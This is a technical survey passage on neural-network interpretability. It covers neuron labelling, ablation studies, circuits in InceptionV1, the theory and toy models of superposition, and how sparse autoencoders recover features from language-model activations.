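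Activation maximization works less well for language than for images, because the search changes its input gradually, which is possible with pixels but not with words. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) applied the method to BERT, a language model from Google, by letting the search produce any vector and then checking which real words lay nearby. The vectors for single neurons generally did not correspond to words. Vectors came close to real words only when the search maximized the activation of 250 to 450 neurons together.

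A neuron's top examples can share an obvious pattern and still lead an annotator who sees only one dataset to mislabel the neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and co-workers studied a set of BERT neurons and annotated each neuron's ten most activating sentences from four datasets, one dataset at a time. Many neurons showed a clear pattern within each dataset, but the pattern changed from one dataset to the next. The top sentences for neuron 221 looked like song titles in one dataset but had nothing to do with songs in another, which was drawn from a Wikipedia-based question-answering collection.

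*Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, lists the three causes that Bolukbasi and co-workers proposed. Every dataset covers only a small part of possible English, annotators make mistakes, and BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The third is the most troubling. If similar sentences lie close together, the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction will probably be neighbours and have something in common, whether or not the network uses that direction. Ten sentences out of 58,645 also reveal little about how the neuron responds to the rest. Bolukbasi and co-workers recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets.

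### Neurons against random directions

The same effect may explain an earlier result that had cast doubt on single neurons as units of meaning. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared neurons in the later layers of vision networks with random directions, which mix many neurons in arbitrary proportions. They found no difference between the two using several methods of analysis. The images that scored highest along a random direction looked as coherent as those that most strongly activated a single neuron. They suggested that meaning lies in the space of activation vectors as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

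Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a measurement. They assembled a set of images in which people had marked the regions that show each of 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Their networks were convolutional, which means that each unit applies the same weights at every position in the image and so produces a map of where it is active. For each unit they set a threshold that only 0.5% of all positions exceed, and treated the positions above it as the unit's guess at where something is. They then compared the guess with the regions that people had marked:

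IoU = area in both the guess and the marked region / area in either

For example, if a unit highlights 100 pixels, lamps cover 150, and 50 pixels are in both, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score over the whole dataset exceeded 0.04. This standard is lenient, since a unit that highlights 100 pixels can pass with only ten of them on a concept that covers 150. They reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. Among units that people had been able to interpret in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early vision network, people judged 71% of the automatic labels to be good descriptions, against 91% of labels written by other people. For such units in the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

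Bau and colleagues tested Szegedy and colleagues' claim on the 256 units of that last layer, in a version of AlexNet that they had trained to recognise places. They rotated the layer's activation vectors at random, so that each new coordinate mixed all the old ones. If meaningful directions were everywhere, about as many concepts should have matched a coordinate after the rotation as before. Instead, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could undo it and leave the network's behaviour unchanged. The original axes were therefore special, as one would expect in a layer with a privileged basis.

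The two results are compatible. The ten or twenty images that activate a random direction most strongly can be coherent even if the direction matches no concept across a whole dataset, and Bau and colleagues measured the match across the dataset. One fifth of the detectors also remained after the rotation, so some random directions did match concepts.

The number of detectors in a layer also depends on its design and training. Adding batch normalization, a step that rescales activations to speed up training, reduced the number considerably, although the network's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. In another AlexNet variant, widening the last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768 produced many more detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not significantly increase the number of distinct concepts detected.

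### Deleting the selective neurons

A neuron can have a clear meaning and still contribute little. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, examined how much a network depends on neurons that respond mainly to one class of image, such as "ship". They gave each neuron a selectivity score,

(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is its average activation for its favourite class and b its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 9 for ships and 1 for everything else scores 0.8, and one that doesn't distinguish between classes scores 0. They then ablated neurons and measured how far the network's accuracy fell.

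Selective units were no more important than the others. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, more selective units tended to matter less, with a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and importance. Almost all of this effect came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. Studying only the units that are easy to label may therefore miss much of what the network depends on.

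The result drew several objections. One is that overall accuracy can hide damage to individual classes. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so if deleting a neuron left the network unable to recognize one of them, accuracy would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that deleting one unit hardly changed overall accuracy but could badly impair the recognition of particular classes. Another objection is that neurons can be redundant. If two neurons do the same job, deleting either one has no effect, so both look unimportant. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), experiments that deleted many neurons together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial after all.

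Leavitt and Morcos's *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) avoided the limits of deletion by penalizing networks during training for developing class-selective neurons. The networks did not need these neurons, and some did better without them. This is strong evidence about class selectivity, but weaker evidence about meaning in general. A neuron that detects wheels responds to cars, lorries and bicycles, so it gets a low selectivity score even though a person could immediately tell what it detects.

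### Zoom In

By 2020, most evidence about single neurons came from what activated them or what happened when they were deleted. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) also used the weights between neurons as evidence. They worked at OpenAI and had spent thousands of hours on one vision network, InceptionV1. In a talk the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compared such a network to a computer program whose variables have unknown meanings. The plan was to understand all the neurons first, and then the weights that connect them.

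*Zoom In* makes three claims, which Olah and colleagues called speculative:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, which are often simply single neurons, and people can understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

The list imitates three claims about living cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Olah and colleagues noted that Schwann's third claim was badly wrong. Their own third claim had the least support of the three. They had seen a few simple detectors recur in several networks, and they called this evidence anecdotal.

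Their best case was a family of neurons in an early layer that detect curves, each at a different angle. Feature visualization and the search for top examples both produced curves. The neurons responded to artificial drawings of curves at the right angle but not to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped responding as the neuron for the next angle became active. Each curve neuron had positive weights, laid out along the shape of its curve, from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, and negative weights from detectors for the opposite orientation. The researchers also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the hand-built version behaved much like the original. These tests are far stronger evidence than a page of top examples, though Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the neurons might also respond to something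 rare besides curves.

Other neurons clearly did respond to more than one thing. Neuron 55 in a layer called 4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these had a common element, but rejected the idea because feature visualization produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car bonnets rather than a shared shape. They called such neurons polysemantic. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already described a neuron whose synthetic image blended a yellow dog and a bathtub no matter where the search for that image began, and reported that neurons in the same part of the network tended to respond to a variety of concepts.

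Polysemantic neurons were a serious problem for the plan to read circuits. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and the weight alone doesn't show which of them the network uses.

The car circuit suggested how polysemantic neurons arise. In a layer called mixed4c, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. They expected the next layer to contain a better car detector, but the car neuron's strongest connections seemed to go to many neurons that mainly detected dogs. The network apparently had a neuron just for cars, then mixed its signal into neurons for other things. The researchers named this superposition and proposed that it saves neurons, because later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely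 appear in the same picture. This is one of several explanations of polysemantic neurons. Both the cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit were re-examined in 2026.

### Labels written by GPT-4

Thousands of hours on one vision network is not a practical rate for language models, which have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the work to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They applied it to every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all. The procedure has three steps:

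1. Explain. GPT-4 receives passages of text in which the neuron was active, with the neuron's activation next to each token, and writes a short description such as "references to dogs".
2. Simulate. GPT-4 receives other passages and the description, but not the activations, and predicts how active the neuron would be on each token.
3. Score. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations, mainly by the correlation between them. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

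Suppose that the real activations for "the old dog chased cats" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. The description "dogs" leads to the prediction 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, which has a correlation of 0.97 with the real activations. "Animals" leads to 0, 0, 10, 0, 10 and scores 0.79. "Old age" leads to 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and scores −0.32. This score lets researchers compare descriptions without relying on anyone's impression of them, and it penalizes overly broad descriptions.

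Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI's researchers said in their announcement that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. The high-scoring explanations may also be weaker than they look. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations more strictly, checking whether a neuron activates on all the texts that fit its description and on no others, and whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles the concept. Even the explanations that GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

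A low score can mean that GPT-4 missed a simple pattern or that the neuron has none. The low scores were partly due to GPT-4, since people wrote better explanations and scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt. But scores also rose for models trained with a different activation function, which suggests that GPT-2 XL's neurons were themselves partly responsible.

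## The theory of superposition and its toy models

In 2020, Olah and colleagues introduced the term "superposition" for their guess about why a vision network mixed the signal of a car detector into neurons that mainly detected dogs. Their guess requires that a layer can hold more features than it has neurons without confusing them too badly. A layer's ability to do this depends on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and on how rarely most features occur.

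### Nearly perpendicular directions

A space with m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random vectors of length one is a sum of m small terms. About half are positive and half are negative, so they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1/√m in size. In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, which puts the two vectors less than one degree from perpendicular.

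A short argument shows how many nearly orthogonal directions are guaranteed to fit in m dimensions. The dot product of two random unit vectors falls outside ±ε with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). N vectors form about N²/2 pairs, so if N is below e^(mε²/4), there is some chance that every pair stays within ±ε, which means such a set must exist. With ε = 0.2, which allows angles from 78 to 102 degrees, this guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and about 2 × 10¹⁷ in 4,000.

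Some overlap always remains. Welch proved in 1974 that among d directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must have a dot product of size √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))) or more (given in Shi, Li and colleagues' 2026 survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). When d is much larger than m, this minimum is close to 1/√m, the typical overlap of random directions.

Sparsity limits the interference that overlap causes, because a readout suffers interference only from features that are active at the same time. If k other features are active at strength 1 in a layer of m dimensions, and their overlaps have random signs, the interference is typically about √(k/m), however many features the layer stores. Suppose that a layer of 1,000 dimensions stores 100,000 features. If ten others are active, the interference is about 0.1, which is small next to a signal of 1. If a thousand are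 active, it is about 1, and the signal is lost.

Parts of this idea are much older. Smolensky and other connectionists of the 1980s represented several things at once by adding their activity patterns together, and they already called the sum a superposition. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, applied the idea to word embeddings. They proved that, under a statistical model of how text arises, the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is approximately a weighted sum of one vector per meaning, with more weight on the common meanings. They then recovered the separate meanings by sparse coding, the method Olshausen and Field had developed for images. Mathematicians who work on compressed sensing study a similar problem, which is how to recover a long list of numbers from far fewer measurements when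 most of the numbers are zero.

### A network with known features

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training would produce such an arrangement. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so they made artificial data with features of their own choosing. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into a vector h with only m numbers, then tries to rebuild it:

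h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the model reads feature i by taking the dot product of h with Wᵢ. Written out for a single feature, the output is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal, the sum is the interference, and a negative bias bᵢ can cancel small amounts of interference. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the loss

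L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i adds to the loss. In one experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before.

When the features were always active, the trained model represented the five most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other 15. As Elhage and colleagues made the data sparser, the model began to represent more than five features. The less important features shared dimensions first, and at high sparsity all the features did. A version without the ReLU never represented more than five features, however sparse the data.

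The ReLU matters because it removes half of the interference. In the linear version, an active feature pushes the output for every overlapping inactive feature away from zero, which increases the squared error whether the push is positive or negative. With the ReLU, a negative push on an inactive feature adds no error because the output stays at zero. Two features can therefore share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. With h = x₁ − x₂, the model recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both outputs are exact if only one feature is active.

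Shi and colleagues calculate the expected error when two features share one dimension and each is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). If both are on, h is zero and the model misses both, so the expected error is 2p². Dedicating the dimension to one feature and reading the other as zero gives an expected error of p. At p = 5%, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, or below one third if the model outputs the average value for the feature it drops.

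In the same example, the best linear readout of either feature explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout becomes almost perfect as they become rarer. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear probe can therefore score poorly even when the information is present.

### Ignoring, sharing and dedicating

Importance matters as well as sparsity. In the two-feature example, let the second feature be I times as important as the first. The three options then have these expected costs:

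| What the model does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ignores the second feature | I × p |
| Ignores the first feature | p |
| Stores both in opposite directions | (1 + I) × p² |

At p = 5%, sharing is the best solution for any I between 1/19 and 19. At p = 40%, it is best only between 2/3 and 3/2, and at 50% it never is. The best solution changes abruptly at these boundaries. At p = 5%, for example, the first feature's weight jumps from 1 to 0 as I rises past 19. Elhage and colleagues compared this to a phase change, such as ice melting.

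They tested the prediction by training ten small networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. The networks fell into the same three regions, mostly with sharp boundaries. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the work, solved the case without biases exactly and found that some transitions are gradual. He also found a fourth solution when both features are important and often active, in which they point the same way with weights of about 0.71. Researchers at Redwood Research, another group that repeated the experiments, found that the map of the regions looks quite different with other activation functions. The existence of the three outcomes is therefore more certain than the exact position of the boundaries.

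### Five features in two dimensions

When there are two dimensions and five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the trained directions form a regular pentagon. Each direction is 72° from its two neighbours and 144° from the other two. For directions of length one, the dot products are cos 72° = 0.309 and cos 144° = −0.809.

The ReLU removes the negative overlaps but not the positive ones, so an active feature would give both of its neighbours a reading of 0.309. A bias of −0.309 cancels this exactly but lowers the active feature's own reading to 0.691. The table shows the five readings for several inputs, with every active feature at strength 1.

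| Features on | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active together, each adds 0.309 to the other, which offsets the bias, so both read correctly. When features 1 and 3 are active together, both read 0, because 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 is below zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.309 from each and falsely reads 0.309 after the bias.

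A better readout could not fix this error. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, so the activation vector is the same whether features 1 and 3 are both on or feature 2 alone is on at strength 0.618. The five directions add up to zero, so the activation vector is also the same whether all five features are on or none are.

How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together for about 2.3% of inputs. If each is active 50% of the time, that rises to about 81%, and the pentagon becomes nearly useless.

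The loss of signal from 1 to 0.691 is easier to correct. Trained networks make the five vectors somewhat longer to compensate for the bias. Stretching them by about 20% and lowering the bias to −0.447 brings the reading of a single full-strength feature back to 1, with its neighbours still at 0. This works less well for weak features. A feature at strength 0.5 reads only about 0.28, and one below 0.31 reads 0.

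### Pairs, triangles and tetrahedra

Larger toy models contain the same kind of pattern many times over. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and each of two opposite features scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 2.5, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension.

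As sparsity varied, these fractions clustered at a few values instead of changing smoothly: 3/4 (four features forming a tetrahedron in three dimensions), 2/3 (a triangle in two), 1/2 (an opposite pair), 2/5 (a pentagon), and 3/8 (a more complicated solid with eight corners). Many of these shapes solve the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel one another. The models combined small shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so features in one shape did not interfere with features in another.

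Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a quirk of their model, and later theory supports this. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis and colleagues studied a similar model that uses squares instead of ReLUs. The features' fractions of a dimension again add up to no more than the number of dimensions, but many features tend to overlap in one large block rather than in small shapes. In this model, sharing dimensions helps only if the features' values have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from rare, large values. An on-off feature has a kurtosis above 3 if it is on less than about 21% of the time, so rarity favours sharing in this model too.

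Real features are also rarely independent. A picture with fur often has ears as well. When Elhage and colleagues made pairs of features always occur together, the model placed them at right angles if it had room and side by side if it did not. With still less room, it merged them into one direction representing their sum. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) extends the work on correlated features and finds that interference between them can help. If fur and ears usually appear together, a reading for ears that rises slightly when fur is present is often correct. The pentagon example treats all interference as noise, which is therefore accurate only for features that are rare and nearly independent.

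Interference may also help explain adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that cause large errors. Small changes to many overlapping features can add up and distort the reading of one important feature. In the toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to extend this result to real networks, where adversarial examples have other possible explanations, and Shi and colleagues still describe the question as unresolved.

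### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition concerns the angles between feature directions, whereas polysemanticity concerns what single neurons respond to. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But a neuron can also respond to several features for other reasons, so polysemanticity does not imply superposition.

One reason is that feature directions can be rotated relative to the neurons while staying perpendicular to each other. In the earlier example, the first neuron responded to both French text and questions, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic. Yet the layer had three neurons for two features, and the features did not interfere.

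*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Training starts from random weights, which can happen to link two features to the same neuron. Noise, or a penalty that discourages activity, can then strengthen that link instead of removing it. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this in simplified models, so it is unclear how often it happens in large ones.

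A neuron can also look polysemantic when it is not. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that the usual measures do not distinguish a neuron that responds to several meanings from one that responds to a single word form with several meanings. A neuron that fires for "bank" in both the river and the financial sense may just be detecting the word.

These causes need different remedies: if the cause is rotation, finding as many directions as there are neurons is enough, but superposition requires a larger dictionary. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. Superposition became the leading explanation largely because it was plausible and appeared in the toy models. Researchers argued in 2026 that it was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the network that first inspired it.

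### Computing with overlapping features

So far the toy model has only had to store features and read them back. A useful network must also compute new features from old ones. Elhage and colleagues tested this kind of computation by training networks to output the absolute value, |x|, of each feature x, which could be positive or negative. Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious method uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can compute the absolute values of 20 features.

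One toy network had 40 neurons and 100 features of declining importance. When all features were always active, each neuron represented a single feature. When features were active 1% of the time, some neurons represented one feature and others represented many. At 0.1%, all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic, and the network computed useful approximations for more features than the obvious method allows. In the intermediate cases, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. A researcher who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would conclude that it had one meaning.

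Elhage and colleagues also traced how some of the sharing worked. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −1/2 for feature B, and output weights of 1/2 to A and 2 to B. If B is −1, the neuron's activation is 1/2, which gives the correct output of 1 for B and a small error of 1/4 for A. If A is 1, the activation is 2, which gives the correct output of 1 for A but a false output of 4 for B. Another neuron, active when A is positive, corrects this by pushing B's output below zero. The network thus converts harmful positive interference into negative interference, which is harmless because the final ReLU removes it.

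In theory, a layer can store far more features than it can compute. If only a fixed, small number of on-off features are active at once, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features for a broad class of tasks. One such task is to compute the AND of each pair in a chosen list of input pairs, where an AND is on only if both inputs are on.

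The proof is a counting argument. A list of M outputs can come in M! different orders, so the network's weights must contain about M log M bits to specify which order to produce. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs about M log M weights. Two connected layers of n neurons each have n² weights between them, so n must be at least about √(M log M). For 1,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors, the limit is around 100,000 outputs. Adler and Shavit also describe networks that come close to this limit when at most two inputs are active.

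The limit applies to a network design that must handle every task in the class, and a single fixed task can require a smaller network. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a one-layer network that computes the AND of every pair among m features with only about m^(2/3) neurons. For a million features, which form about 500 billion pairs, that is 10,000 neurons if one ignores logarithmic factors.

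Their method, as Shi and colleagues describe it, connects each neuron to a random set of inputs and gives it a bias of −1, so that it activates only if at least two of its inputs are on. To detect whether both inputs in a pair are on, a readout averages all the neurons connected to both. Any one of these neurons may be responding to some other pair, but if few inputs are on, averaging mostly removes these errors.

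However, the ignored factors can be enormous. In a related construction, the number of neurons grows as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. For a million inputs, that eighth power is about 25 billion. These results show how the required size grows, but they are of little use for predicting what a network of a given size can do.

A designed network also doesn't show that training would find the same solution. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about this. In 2025, Braun and co-workers trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network did better than it would have by computing 50 of them perfectly and ignoring the rest, which they took as evidence of computation in superposition. The following year, Bhagat and co-workers showed that each feature's target had accidentally included some of the other features. When they removed this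 mixing, the advantage disappeared.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained networks on the clean version of the task. With squared error as the loss, the network again served only half of the features. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it used five to seven neurons for each feature and each neuron for 10 to 12 features. Whether computation in superposition emerges therefore depends on the training objective. Language models train on a different objective, based on the probability they assign to the next token.

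Hänni and colleagues show that a suitable layer with random weights already lets a linear map read the AND of every pair of features. A probe that can read "French and legal" from a layer is therefore weak evidence that training built a feature for that combination.

### Evidence from language models

A toy model can show that superposition is possible, that training sometimes produces it, and under what conditions it is useful, but not that a particular large model uses it. Elhage and colleagues chose the features, how many there were and how often they occurred, and they trained the network to preserve them. In a language model, we don't know what the features are, how many there are, how often they occur, or how much training rewards the network for preserving them.

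*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for superposition in seven Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used sparse probes, which try to detect a feature from only k neurons. A feature may have a neuron to itself if that neuron is enough to detect it, but its representation may be shared across several neurons if the probe needs more than one.

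Gurnee and colleagues began with 21 compound terms such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. These are good candidates for superposition because there are very many two-word phrases but only one can end at any given token, so they never interfere by being active together. In the early layers, many single neurons responded to a given term but not to its two words in other combinations. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. For "social security", they found three such neurons in one layer. None was reliable alone, but the sum of their activations separated the term almost perfectly from everything else tested. Each neuron responded to different unrelated phrases, so all three rarely responded together to anything but "social security".

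In the middle layers, by contrast, single neurons seemed to respond to higher-level features, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Setting the French neuron to zero increased the smallest model's loss on French text by 8% and hardly affected other languages. In the largest model, ablating one neuron increased the loss by only 0.2%. This contrast fits the toy models, in which important features are the last to share a dimension.

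The results for compound terms are among the most direct evidence of superposition in a real language model, but they have other possible explanations. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a feature may need several neurons because it is a combination of simpler features. A probe for living female footballers might use one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "football". This explanation is less likely for "social security", because the three neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. But Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 terms in layers with thousands of neurons, so they did not identify more features than dimensions. They also found that early layers have the large input weights and negative biases that the theory predicts, but this evidence is indirect.

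Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the toy model to study scaling laws, the regular improvement of language models as they grow. They modified the model to control how much superposition it used, and gave its features unequal frequencies. With little superposition, the loss came from the features that the model ignored, so the benefit of extra width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the model represented nearly all features, and the loss came from their overlaps. The overlap between the directions of two features shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the width. The loss depends on the squared overlap, so it shrank as 1/m across a broad range of feature frequencies.

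They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that converts the final activation vector into predictions. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models from published results. At α = 0.91, doubling the width reduces this part of the loss by about 47%, compared with 50% at α = 1.

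The exponents are close to the prediction, but the overlaps are weak evidence. More than 50,000 tokens cannot all have perpendicular directions in a few thousand dimensions, so the vectors in this matrix must overlap whatever the model learns. Random directions would also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. Shi and colleagues also note that the analysis did not measure the intermediate layers, where researchers look for most features. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not solve their toy model mathematically and that part of the loss must come from the processing in those layers. They also cite a rival model in which loss falls as 1/width because many units perform the same task and their errors average out. They consider it less relevant to language models, which have far more things to represent than dimensions.

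## How a sparse autoencoder recovers features, and tests where the answer is known

If a layer stores its features in overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions from the activation vectors alone, without knowing which features are active for a given input. Methods that look for perpendicular directions find too few feature directions when there is superposition. Sparse autoencoders can find more because they assume that only a few features are active at a time.

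### Sparse coding

The method has its roots in research on vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular positions and angles. They took small patches from photographs of natural scenes and modelled each patch as a weighted sum of patterns:

patch ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

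The patterns φ are the same for all patches and form the dictionary. The weights a differ from patch to patch and form the code. Olshausen and Field looked for the patterns and weights that minimize

(squared error of the rebuilt patch) + λ × (cost of the weights)

where the cost is low if most weights are close to zero, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The procedure alternates between two steps. It finds the best weights for each patch with the current patterns, then changes the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error.

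The patterns that emerged were localized and oriented, each at its own scale, like the receptive fields of the cells, even though the objective includes no term for edges. Sparsity was essential to this result. In a companion article, Olshausen and Field (1996) showed that principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the patches vary most, do not look like these receptive fields. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they considered dictionaries with more patterns than the images have effective dimensions. The patterns then overlap, so many codes rebuild the same patch, and the preference for sparsity determines which code is used.

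Researchers later applied sparse coding to language. Klindt and colleagues describe a test in which people pick the odd word out of a group in which the others all score highly on one coordinate. In 2015 Faruqui and co-workers found that people succeeded 57% of the time with ordinary word embeddings and 71% with sparse versions of them. In 2021 Yun and co-workers applied sparse coding to BERT, a transformer, using one dictionary for all its layers so they could see in which layers the different senses of a word separated. Their evidence that the directions were meaningful came from inspecting examples.

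### Encoder, decoder and loss

Sparse coding has to solve a new optimization problem for every vector, which is slow when there are billions of them. A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a single layer of neurons that estimates the code in one step. The standard version, as Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, describe it, has two parts:

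f = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Df + b

Here h is the activation vector from the model under study. The encoder matrix E has one row per latent. The encoder subtracts the bias b from h, takes the dot product of the result with each latent's row, and adds that latent's bias from c. The vector f holds the latents' activations. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction of one latent, and these columns form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and adds up the results to produce the reconstruction ĥ.

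Elhage and colleagues' toy model compressed many features into a few dimensions and then read them out with a ReLU. An SAE works in the opposite order, expanding the compressed vector into many latents and then compressing them again.

Training usually minimizes the loss

L = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latents' activations. The L1 penalty favours codes with few active latents, and it has a slope that training can follow. A direct count of active latents has no such slope, because it changes in jumps. Suppose a vector has length 1 and points in the French direction. A single latent pointing in that direction reconstructs it with an activation of 1. Two perpendicular latents, each 45° from the French direction, would need activations of about 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. Both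 reconstructions are perfect, but the single latent has the lower penalty. A penalty on the squared activations would be the same in both cases, because 0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1.

The decoder's columns have to keep a fixed length, normally one. Otherwise training could make every column ten times as long and every activation a tenth as large, which would reduce the penalty without making the code any sparser.

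### Training step by step

1. Choose a model and a layer, run a large amount of text through the model, and collect the layer's activation vector for each token. The model's own weights do not change.
2. Choose the number of latents and the value of λ, and start the SAE with random weights.
3. Encode and decode a batch of a few thousand activation vectors, and calculate the loss.
4. Change the SAE's weights and biases slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and rescale the decoder's columns to length one.
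5. Repeat with new batches until the loss stops falling.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, 32 times the number of dimensions in the model's residual stream. Each run used 500 million tokens and took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

The procedure doesn't label the latents, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one responds to, just as they do with neurons. They also have to choose the size of the dictionary. If it is too small, the SAE leaves out rare features or merges them with others. If it is too large, training takes more compute, and some latents may be duplicates or never activate.

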